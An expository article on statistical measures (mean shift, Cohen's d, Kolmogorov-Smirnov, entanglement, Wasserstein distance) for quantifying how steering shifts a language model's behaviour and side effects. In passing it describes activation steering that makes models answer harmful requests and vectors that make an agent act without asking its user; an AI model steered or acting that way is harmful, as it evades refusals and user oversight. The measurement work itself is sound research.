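# Choosing a distance measure for how far steering moves a language model's behaviour

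## Behaviour as a distribution of trait scores

A large language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Steering a model means deliberately changing its behaviour, such as by making it terser or readier to contradict the user. Because the same model gives different answers to the same prompt, comparing one answer from before steering with one from after shows very little about how far the behaviour moved. The comparison has to be between two distributions. Statisticians have several measures of the distance between distributions, which differ in which changes they register, how many samples they need and how easily someone can manipulate their results.

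The easiest way to steer a model is by prompt. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) opened the model's instructions with "You abide by the following principles" and then listed statements, such as one on the importance of doing a thorough job. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights through further training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three open models to take on 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a malevolent one, each starting from a handwritten list of about ten first-person sentences. A third method edits the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads and writes, without changing the prompt or the weights. It adds a vector v to the activation h at some layer, so that h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling,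 Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a guide to IBM's steering software, takes v to be the average difference between activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and subtracts ten times v at layer 15 of a Llama 2 chat model. The unsteered model agreed with a claim that fitted the user's stated views, while the steered model replied that it had no personal opinions.

All of these methods can cause side effects, which are changes in traits that the person steering did not mean to touch. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to make texts harder to read, and the texts also came out more formal, although the two scores can in principle move independently. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to explain science in the manner of a rubber duck, and it also began urging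 users to let their friendships drift away. Documents from an earlier round of training had described a fictitious character with both habits. The fullest count for activation steering comes from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, where Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours on three open models. They paired each steered behaviour with the others, and between 33 and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for every behaviour steered. The score on the target trait is therefore a poor guide to how far the behaviour as a whole has moved.

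### From prompts to a table

The measurement starts with a fixed set of prompts, used both before and after steering. The prompts limit which traits can show. A model can't soothe an angry customer, for example, if every prompt asks for code. Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts, including vague requests ("Book me a flight"), broken code and borderline harmful questions.

Next, the researcher samples outputs, usually several per prompt. A scorer gives each output one number per trait, called the trait score. The scorer can be a rule, such as the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Chang and colleagues used to compute reading difficulty from sentence length and syllables per word. It can also be a classifier. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applied a toxicity classifier to models before and after fine-tuning. A third option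 is a second language model, called a judge, that rates the output against a written rubric. Ong and colleagues used a judge that returned scores from 1 to 4.

The scores go into a table with a row for each output and a column for each trait. Ong and colleagues sampled four outputs per prompt at each of five steering strengths, so each combination of vector and strength has a table of 384 rows and 67 columns.

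The profile is the joint distribution of all the trait scores over the fixed prompts, a notion that Miehling and colleagues define formally in their 2024 paper. "Joint" means only that the scores in a row stay together, so that the profile records how often each combination of scores turns up. Cut the table into columns and each column gives a marginal distribution, the distribution of one trait's scores with all other traits ignored. Trait correlation is the degree to which two traits rise and fall together across outputs. For scores A and B the usual coefficient is

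r = (mean of A×B − mean of A × mean of B) / (standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B).

It runs from −1, where one trait is high exactly when the other is low, through 0 to 1, where they move in lockstep.

A profile depends on the prompts and the scorer as well as the model, so changing the prompts or the scorer will shift it even if the model stays the same. Part of any correlation between traits also comes from differences between prompts. If coding prompts draw long, technical answers and greetings draw short, plain ones, then length and technicality correlate across the table even if they are unrelated among the answers to any one prompt. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, the numerator of r is the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance of the prompts' mean scores. Steering can change either part, and separating them requires sampling each prompt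 repeatedly.

### Two traits, a hundred outputs

Take 100 outputs and two traits, warmth and flattery, and let the scorer mark each output simply as high or low on each. The counts before and after steering are these:

| Warmth | Flattery | Outputs before | Outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 25 | 45 |
| high | low | 25 | 5 |
| low | high | 25 | 5 |
| low | low | 25 | 45 |

Warmth is high in 50 of 100 replies both before and after steering, and so is flattery. Each trait is as common as it was, but the two now occur together more often. Steering raises the share of warm replies that are also flattering from 50% to 90%. A user who wants warmth without flattery therefore gets it in 5% of all replies, down from 25%.

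Steering changes only the correlation between the two traits. If we score high as 1 and low as 0, each trait has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 both before and after steering. Before steering, a quarter of the outputs are high on both traits, so the correlation is r = (0.25 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0. After steering, the share is 0.45, so r = (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.8. The example therefore tests whether a distance measure detects a change in correlation alone.

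### Scoring every trait on the same output

Suppose a researcher scores warmth on one batch of 100 outputs and flattery on another, and each batch has 50 high scores. The researcher can't match individual warmth scores to flattery scores, so the two lists are consistent with the profile from before steering, the profile from after it, and any other with a correlation between −1 and 1. If both batches answer the same prompts, the researcher can recover the part of the correlation that comes from differences between prompts. Even larger batches won't reveal the part that comes from differences between outputs to the same prompt.

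Many datasets in this field score each item on only one trait. Miehling and colleagues define their profile as a joint distribution, but each statement in their data is labelled for a single trait. The profile therefore reduces to a set of marginals, and the paper lists the inability to study traits jointly among its limitations. Hahm and colleagues wrote ten questions for each behaviour and collected 100 responses per behaviour. A question about the model's favourite tree tests for a fondness for acacias, and the answer gives no evidence about a fondness for owls. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 steering methods on 15 metrics, most of which come from separate benchmarks for traits such as knowledge, mathematics and social bias, each with its own prompts. Such designs are reasonable, since a mathematics test is a poor place to look for social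 bias.

Three of the scores in that suite do share a scale: how clearly a response expresses the target concept, how relevant it is and how fluent it is. Yang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the three for each response, which is zero if any of them is zero. Two methods with identical averages on all three scores can therefore get different overall marks, because a method whose zeros fall on the same few responses has fewer responses marked zero than one whose zeros are spread across many.

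Correlation between two traits across outputs is easy to confuse with the tendency of their averages to move together as steering gets stronger. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, added vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits at ten strengths and correlated the traits' mean scores across those strengths. Two traits' averages can rise together even if the traits are uncorrelated among the outputs at every strength, and the reverse happens in the warmth and flattery example. Measurements by Ong and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of correlation differ widely in practice. One pattern, elaborate versus terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance in how steering moves their 67 behaviours, while the leading pattern in unsteered outputs accounts for at most 10%.

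Correlations between traits carry information about a model. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) compares how traits correlate in three models, given identical persona prompts, with how they correlate in people. Human data matched other human data at 0.558. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched human data at 0.056, which is effectively no resemblance, and the other two models came much closer to people. But some correlations follow from how the traits are defined. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) scored an agent as autonomous if it never asked the user for help and as deferential if it asked at least once. These two scores correlate at −1 for any model that sometimes asks and sometimes doesn't.

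### What to compare, and with which distance

Comparing the two tables requires two separate choices, whether to compare the profiles jointly or one trait at a time, and which distance to use. Discussions often conflate the two and blame the distance for a failure that comes from comparing traits separately. In the example, any distance will miss the change if one applies it to warmth alone and then to flattery alone, because the marginals are identical. Richter and colleagues first choose to compare distributions of a single trait's scores, then state their test for a general distance between two such distributions, and only after that pick a particular distance.

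A distance is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it measures the size of a change but not its direction. If half of a model's replies flatter the user, steering that raises the share to 80% and steering that cuts it to 20% can be equally far from the original distribution. A joint distance also combines the wanted change and the side effects in one number. To find which trait moved, and in which direction, the reader has to compare the trait columns separately.

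Scorer error affects every measure computed from the table. Suppose a judge correctly labels a fraction q₁ of the outputs that have a trait (its sensitivity) and a fraction q₀ of those that lack it (its specificity). If the true rate is θ, the expected measured rate is q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). When the judge is equally accurate before and after steering, the expected measured change is the true change multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives a factor of 0.85. Correlations shrink more. Independent errors at those rates on both traits would reduce the example's correlation from 0.8 to about 0.58.

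Judge error is a bigger problem when it changes with the steering. If specificity drops to 0.85 on steered outputs, perhaps because a chattier style misleads the judge, a trait that stays at 50% will seem to rise from 47.5% to 52.5%. Sampling more outputs does not remove this bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that estimates sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled outputs. By the same reasoning, comparing two models would require human-labelled outputs from both.

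Part of any measured correlation between traits may also come from the scorer. In a study of essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that judges' errors on different traits correlate at 0.264 on average. This is a "halo" effect, in which a good impression on one trait raises the score on another. Human markers show it too, and in a matched comparison no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters.

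Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Ong and colleagues' second judge agreed with the first at 0.93, yet blind human ratings reproduced the first judge's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found judges that scored 0.945 for holding steady under irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to edits that changed what they were judging. Rule-based scores avoid this problem and are easy to audit, which is why Chang and colleagues chose them, but few traits of interest can be measured by sentence length and syllable counts.

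There are four common ways to compare two distributions. Trait-by-trait summaries compare the marginals one at a time, for instance by the change in each trait's mean. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs or two score vectors are. The kernel defines a feature space, and MMD is the distance between the two distributions' average positions in that space. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio, in nats, of the probabilities that the two distributions give to samples from the first. It can be computed from the models' own probabilities for their text, without a scorer.

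## Measuring each trait separately

The simplest way to compare the two tables is one column at a time. For each trait, the researcher reports the difference between the average scores before and after steering, ignoring every other column. The result is in the trait's own units and has a sign, so anyone can understand "formality rose by 12 points" without knowing statistics. It also shows which trait moved, which someone needs to know to undo a side effect. The method works when each prompt tests only one trait, as in many existing datasets. Adding traits to the table doesn't make the existing estimates noisier, because the error in a column's average depends on the number of outputs and the spread of that column's scores.

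### Three ways to compare one column

The mean shift is a trait's average score after steering minus its average before. Yap, for example, steered a 35-billion-parameter model towards autonomy and counted how often it asked the user for help in 50 simulated agent tasks. The average fell from 1.04 requests per task to 0.12, a mean shift of −0.92.

Whether 0.92 is a lot depends on how much the count varies anyway. The standardised mean shift, or Cohen's d, divides the mean shift by the typical spread of the scores:

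d = (mean after − mean before) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after steering. In Yap's case they were 1.65 and 0.33, so s is about 1.2 and d is about −0.8. Dividing by the spread puts a count of requests and a rating from 1 to 4 on the same scale. But if steering also makes the answers more alike, s shrinks and d can grow without the mean moving any further, so it is safer to report both d and the change in the mean. Estimates of d from 50 tasks are also imprecise. In Yap's results, the same steering raised the number of calls to other tools, such as web search, by d = 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

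Neither figure registers a change in the shape of a distribution. Suppose a judge rates bluntness from 1 to 5. Before steering every answer gets a 3, and afterwards half get a 1 and half get a 5. The mean is 3 both times. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does catch this. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of outputs that score x or less before and after steering. In the bluntness example D is 0.5. For a trait that is either present or absent, D is just the absolute change in its rate. The test then turns D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution.

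A p-value is a poor guide to how far a trait moved. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used the test to detect unannounced changes to a model. In one experiment they had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 imaginary book reviews under each of three system prompts. One prompt was plain. The other two added a line calling the model either the "darkest and saddest" or the "brightest and happiest" ever, along with an instruction to ignore that line. A dictionary-based scorer rated each review's sentiment from −1 to 1. The average was 0.584 with the plain prompt, 0.420 with the gloomy line and 0.480 with the cheerful one. The gloomy line moved the mean about 1.6 times as far as the cheerful one, yet the two p-values against the plain prompt were nearly the same, around 10⁻²⁵. The p-values also don't show that the cheerful line, surprisingly, made the reviews less positive.

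### Combining the columns

When many traits are tested, some will show a "significant" change by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 67 traits a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00075. Fisher's method instead pools the p-values of k traits into one statistic, −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₖ), and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. It assumes that the tests are independent, so if two traits usually move together, it counts much of the same evidence twice.

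Testing each column separately can be more sensitive than testing them jointly. Dima and colleagues mixed texts from an OpenAI model with texts from its successor, and checked how small a difference in the mixture each test could detect. With 11,000 texts per sample, Fisher's method applied to word count, sentiment and lexical diversity detected every difference of 4 percentage points. A multivariate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same three features detected every difference of 10 points but none of 5. The models are old, and this is only one of many possible joint tests. But a joint test has to cover many more kinds of difference, which probably makes it less sensitive to changes that are already visible in the separate columns.

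People who compare steering methods often want a size rather than a test result, and a single size at that. Averaging the signed shifts won't do, because a rise in one trait cancels a fall in another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, use the root mean square and call it entanglement:

entanglement = √( (1/m) × Σ (score after − score before)² )

The sum runs over the m datasets that test something other than the steered behaviour. The full set of 17 datasets covers harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. Each has its own prompts and gives one score per model. Siu and colleagues applied five activation steering methods to three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination or away from bias, and then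 ran the other tests.

Reasoning hardly moved, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement moved most, by more than 10% for the worst-affected area in Llama-3.1-8B and by around 5% in the other two models. Entanglement more than doubled in many cases when the team dropped a filter that rejects steering vectors which disturb the model too much on ordinary prompts.

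Squaring and averaging lose a good deal of information:

- The direction goes. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right, and both shifts simply add to entanglement.
- Improvements count as damage. Steering two of the models to answer harmful requests also made them less likely to distort a user's opinion when rewriting it, and this raises entanglement too.
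- A single large side effect looks the same as many small ones. If one of 16 scores moves by 20 points and the rest stay put, entanglement is 5, exactly as if all 16 had moved by 5. The largest drop that Siu and colleagues found in a social behaviour was 76%, far above any of the averages.

Entanglement is also positive when steering does nothing, because scores vary between samples from the same model. A reader needs to know this noise floor, measured between two samples of the unsteered model, before treating a small entanglement value as evidence of a side effect.

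Siu and colleagues then divide the improvement in the steered behaviour by entanglement. A weak method can have a high ratio if its side effects are even smaller than its gain. The highest ratio for reducing bias is 8.70, although none of the bias interventions had an effectiveness above 20%. A negative ratio must mean that steering moved its target the wrong way, because entanglement is a root mean square and can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead read negative ratios as cases where entanglement outweighs the improvement.

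The separate scores, which are also published, are more useful. Two of the methods reduced one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, inventing facts. One of them also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, but the other made it do so more often.

### Listing what else moved

People who measure traits separately usually handle related traits by steering one and listing the shifts in the others. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for nervousness and carelessness. The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. Adding twice the nervousness vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points, from 13.0 to 96.8, and carelessness by 15.4, from 2.8 to 18.2.

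Feng and colleagues consider the side effect small because it is only 18% of the intended effect. But at half the strength, the intended shift was 32.6 points and the side effect was 7.7 points, or 24% as large. Carelessness rose more than sixfold from its starting score. Other pairs of traits were much closer to independent. With the vector for being outgoing held constant, varying the vector for compassion moved the extraversion score by at most 1.2 points.

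A list of the changes in each trait can help predict what a combination of vectors will do. The vector for inventiveness alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and the one for nervousness raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. Changes can't always add up this way, because scores stop at 100. The dependability vector raised dependability by only 0.2 points, since the model already scored 93.5.

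The list doesn't show how steering affects traits that aren't on it. The carelessness vector raised the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer from 25.3% to 29.1%. The nervousness vector also makes answers more careless, but it lowered that share to 21.1%, so inferring its effect on safety from the rise in carelessness would have given the wrong direction.

Steering two related traits at once is harder. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that should be warm but not sycophantic. The unsteered model chose the sycophantic answer to 85.0% of test questions and the warm answer to 61.5%. Steering against sycophancy cut the sycophantic rate to 46.0%, but it also cut the warm rate to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector raised the warm rate to only 30.0%.

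Their remedy first transforms the activations so that the two vectors are at right angles, then moves each activation to a set position along each vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. With this method, warmth reached 43.0% at the same level of sycophancy as with the two ordinary vectors, still well short of the unsteered 61.5%.

Ogasawara and colleagues score a trait by the model's log-odds of choosing the answer that shows it. To measure interference between two traits, they hold the first trait's steering strength fixed, vary the second's, and take the standard deviation of the first trait's average score. They then average the results over the first trait's steering strengths. Across closely related pairs, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, interference was 1.508 with ordinary steering and 0.827 with the new method.

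A trait that barely responds to steering would also look insensitive, so they checked how far the first trait could still move. Its range roughly doubled, from 1.550 to 3.221, when the second trait was steered down. It is less certain that the right angles between the vectors caused the drop in sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking, from 0.316 to 0.102, although those two vectors were already nearly at right angles. Much of the drop may come from setting positions.

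Steering vectors at right angles can still have much the same effect on behaviour. Yap built five vectors, for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.086. The table gives Cohen's d for each vector's effect on four scores. It leaves out the deference score, which is the autonomy score reversed.

| Steering vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
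|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the model more autonomous, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence and deference vectors each reduced the trait they were named after. Yap concludes that all five vectors mostly move the model along one axis, from asking the user to acting alone.

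The evidence is limited because all the scores come from the agent's recorded turns and tool calls, and because most of the vectors act at different layers of the model, which makes a low cosine similarity between them hard to interpret. But the vectors for tool use and risk-taking act at the same layer. Their cosine similarity is −0.065, and both raised autonomy.

Here a plain list of signed shifts shows how traits are related under steering, but only on average. The table doesn't show which traits occur together in the same output. The five scores also don't fully describe what the model did. For example, steering for autonomy made code execution 48% of its tool calls, while steering for tool use, at a higher strength, made web searches 88% of them.

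### Movement towards a goal

Chang and colleagues take into account how much change was requested, which the measures described so far do not. They score each text on reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length, all by fixed rules. Formality, for instance, depends on the balance of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. They then rescale each attribute so that 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of a collection of 8,303 texts. For length, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509.

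Each text is now a point in a four-dimensional "goal-space". Call the original text z₀, the point the user asks for z\*, and the model's rewrite ẑ. Writing ‖ ‖ for straight-line length, the three measures are:

- steering error = ‖z\* − ẑ‖
- miscalibration = (length of the part of z\* − ẑ that lies along z\* − z₀) / ‖z\* − z₀‖
- orthogonality = (length of the part of z\* − ẑ at right angles to z\* − z₀) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

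Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the actual movement that was perpendicular to the requested change, so it measures side effects.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality. The user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 and formality unchanged, but the model's rewrite scores 0.6 on difficulty and 0.7 on formality. It misses the goal by 0.1 on difficulty and 0.4 on formality, so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.41. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Orthogonality is the unrequested change in formality divided by the total distance the text moved, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

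The main test used 64 texts from news, social media, novels and television synopses, with 32 requests for each. Each request named three of the four attributes and specified a small, medium or large change for each. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking random levels of each attribute. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one. The model's median was 0.718, the best of the Llama 3 models, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Larger models had lower miscalibration but did little better on side effects.

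Steering error was higher when a request went against the usual relation between traits. It was 0.404 for requests to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions.

Better rewrites exist among a model's possible outputs. When the researchers sampled four rewrites from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one with the lowest error, the median error was 0.404, lower than any model achieved in a single try. Each further doubling of the number of samples cut the error by at most 0.031.

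They also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with steering error as the penalty, in a simpler space with only reading difficulty and formality. The average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 from choosing the best of 128 samples. Nearly all of the improvement was in miscalibration, which fell from 0.986 to 0.294. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. It started low partly because, before this training, the model copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, and copying causes no side effects.

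Chang and colleagues also report that training disentangled the two attributes, because the gap in orthogonality between same-direction and opposite-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But the gap closed mainly because orthogonality on same-direction requests got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests it barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

These measures compare each rewrite with its own source and goal, so they catch side effects that cancel in an average. If half the rewrites come out 0.2 too formal and half 0.2 too informal, the mean shift in formality is zero, even though every rewrite has a side effect.

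For the same reason, steering error is not a distance between distributions. Suppose a model gets two requests and answers each with the text meant for the other. The pooled outputs match the pooled goals exactly, so any distance between the two distributions is zero, but the steering error can be large. The steerability indices of Miehling and colleagues, by contrast, do compare distributions, using the Wasserstein distance. Steering error also needs a goal for every output, which a request to rewrite a text provides but a general instruction to be warmer does not.

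Steering error combines several traits in one number, but it depends only weakly on whether the traits are wrong in the same rewrites. The average squared error doesn't depend on this at all, because the squared error is the sum of the squared errors on the separate traits. Taking the square root for each rewrite introduces some dependence. If two traits are each wrong by 0.3 in half of the rewrites, the average error is 0.21 when they are wrong in the same half and 0.30 when they are wrong in different halves.

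### When every column stays the same

The main objection to measuring traits separately is that behaviour can change while the distribution of scores for each trait stays the same, as in the warmth and flattery example. The mean shift, Cohen's d and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov D are all zero there, and sampling more outputs would not change that.

Defenders of separate measures can answer this by adding a line to the report while keeping the same kind of measure. Someone who worries about warmth turning into flattery can list the correlation between the two next to their mean shifts. Here the correlation goes from 0 to 0.8, which is too large a change to be noise, since the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1 with 100 outputs. The extra line is as easy to read as the others because it has a sign and names the pair of traits that changed.

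This works well when the researcher knows in advance which pairs of traits matter. It requires scoring both traits on the same outputs, which rules out the one-trait datasets that make separate measurement convenient. Siu and colleagues could not add such a line to their results. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for four traits to 2,211 for 67. At that point the researcher is effectively comparing whole correlation matrices, as some studies do.

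Even checking every pair of traits can miss a change. Suppose a model's replies can be warm, flattering or hesitant, and all eight combinations of these traits, including none, are equally common. After steering, each reply shows either exactly two of the traits or none, and these four combinations are equally common. Each trait still appears in half of the replies and every pair is still uncorrelated, but no reply now shows all three traits or only one.

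## Wasserstein distance: how far probability must be moved

In the earlier bluntness example, steering turns answers that all score 3 into half 1s and half 5s. If it produced half 2s and half 4s instead, the mean shift and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov D would be the same, even though the change would be smaller. The Wasserstein distance is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, because it depends on both how many scores moved and how far. Researchers can apply it to one trait or to a whole profile.

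The usual picture is of two piles of earth, one shaped like the distribution before steering and the other like the distribution afterwards. A transport plan specifies how much earth to carry from each spot in the first pile to each spot in the second. Each load costs its weight times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. For two distributions P and Q,

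W_p(P, Q) = ( min over J of Σ J(x, y) × d(x, y)^p )^(1/p)

where J(x, y) is the share of probability that plan J moves from score x to score y, and d(x, y) is the distance between those scores. The number p is the order. At order 1, moving probability twice as far costs twice as much. At order 2 it costs four times as much, so a few long moves can dominate the result.

### On a single trait

With only one trait, the cheapest plan is easy to find. Sort the scores from before and after steering, then match the lowest with the lowest, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on. The order-1 distance is the average gap between matched scores. It is also the area between the two cumulative distributions, as De Angelis and Gray prove in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021):

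W₁ = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx

At any point x, the gap between the two cumulative distribution curves is the share of probability that must cross x. Adding up these gaps over the whole scale gives the least possible transport. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov D uses the same two curves but takes only the largest gap.

Here is a small case with 100 outputs on a five-point scale:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
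| Before steering | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After method A | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After method B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0.2 for both methods, because each replaces the 20 outputs that scored 1 with 20 that have other scores, and total variation doesn't depend on what those other scores are. The order-1 Wasserstein distance also counts how far the scores moved, and it is 0.2 points for A and 0.8 points for B.

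The optimal transport plan may differ from what happened to individual outputs. Method B may have turned 20 answers from 1s into 5s, or raised 80 answers by one point each. Both plans give 0.8 at order 1. At order 2 the many short moves give a smaller value, so the distance is √0.8, or about 0.89, even if the answers actually jumped from 1 to 5.

If steering raises scores all along the distribution, the order-1 distance equals the difference in means. The two are equal exactly when one distribution stochastically dominates the other, meaning that each of its quantiles (its median, its 90th percentile and so on) is at least as high as the other's. Otherwise the cumulative curves cross, and the distance exceeds the difference in means by twice the smaller of two areas between the curves, the area where the first is higher and the area where the second is. In the bluntness example that ends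 in 1s and 5s, each area is 1, so the distance is 2 although the mean hasn't moved.

Sauerberg (2026), in *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, derives this identity and checks how much the crossings matter in 69,188 comparisons of ages at death between countries. The curves cross in 59.8% of them, but the crossings account for an average of only 0.118 years of distance out of 3.69. American and Czech men are one exception. Their life expectancies in 2019 were only 0.27 years apart, but the Wasserstein distance was 2.63 years, because Czech men survived better up to the age of 71 and American men did afterwards. For steering, it is just as easy to compare the distance with the mean shift. If they agree, the mean shift is enough, and its sign also shows the direction of the change.

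*Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) proposes a signed version of the distance that drops the absolute value from the integral. The signed version shows the direction of the shift, but it equals the difference in means.

### Several traits at once

The definition also works for a joint profile, where x and y are rows of trait scores and d(x, y) can be the straight-line distance between them. But rows with several scores have no natural order, so sorting no longer finds the plan that moves probability the least.

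If both profiles are Gaussian, there is a closed form at order 2:

W₂² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the lists of trait means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and tr sums the diagonal of a matrix. Researchers who evaluate image generators call this formula the Fréchet distance. With one trait it reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. If steering moves a mean from 50 to 53 and a standard deviation from 10 to 14, the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. The trace term, which *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) calls the Bures metric, is zero when steering adds the same amount to every output's scores, because the covariances don't change.

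Ratings from 1 to 4 are not Gaussian, and for non-Gaussian distributions the formula gives only a lower bound on the order-2 distance. This bound can be zero even when the profile has changed. That happens in the earlier example where replies end up with exactly two of three traits or none, because every mean and covariance stays the same.

The alternative is to search numerically for the plan with the least total movement. This is quick for a few hundred rows, such as the 384-row tables in the side-effects study by Ong and colleagues. But the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows, so people with larger tables often use one of two approximations.

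The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both profiles onto many random directions and averages over them. Each projection turns a row of scores into a single number, so the distance along that direction can again be computed by sorting. The method doesn't produce a joint transport plan, and a change that shows in only a few directions shrinks in the average. If steering shifts a profile of 67 traits by one unit without otherwise changing it, the order-2 sliced distance is 1/√67, or about 0.12. With only a few random directions, the result also depends on which ones were drawn.

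The entropy-regularised distance, usually computed with Sinkhorn's algorithm, keeps the full set of traits but adds a penalty that favours plans which spread the probability from each point over many destinations. A computer can find the best such plan quickly by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix in turn until their totals match the two distributions. But the spreading moves probability unnecessarily. If a trait is 0 in half the outputs and 1 in the other half, the average distance that probability moves from this distribution to itself is 0.5 under a very strong penalty, rather than zero.

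Subtracting each distribution's transport cost to itself corrects this, but the result still depends on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses. With a very strong penalty, the corrected measure becomes a form of maximum mean discrepancy.

### Why people choose it

The simplest reason to use the Wasserstein distance is that many trait scores are ordered. The distance is larger when a judge's rating changes from 1 to 5 than when it changes from 1 to 2. At order 1, it is also in the units of the score, so it can be reported directly as, for example, "0.8 points on a five-point scale".

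The Wasserstein distance also measures how far apart two distributions are when they have no scores in common, an advantage that *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) emphasises. Suppose every answer scores 3 before steering, 4 under mild steering and 5 under strong steering. Compared with the unsteered scores, both steered distributions have a total variation of 1, its maximum, and an infinite KL divergence. The Wasserstein distance is 1 under mild steering and 2 under strong steering.

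For the same reason, trivial changes in scoring don't produce large Wasserstein distances. If an updated classifier returns 3.01 wherever it used to return 3.00, total variation jumps from 0 to 1, while the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) makes the similar point that when two distributions differ only in fine ripples, the Wasserstein distance between them shrinks as the ripples get finer.

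Using Wasserstein distance assumes that the gaps between scores are meaningful. On a judge's five-point scale, it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the rubric may not support. Relabelling the top score as 10 would change the Wasserstein distance but not total variation or D, because they don't depend on the spacing between scores.

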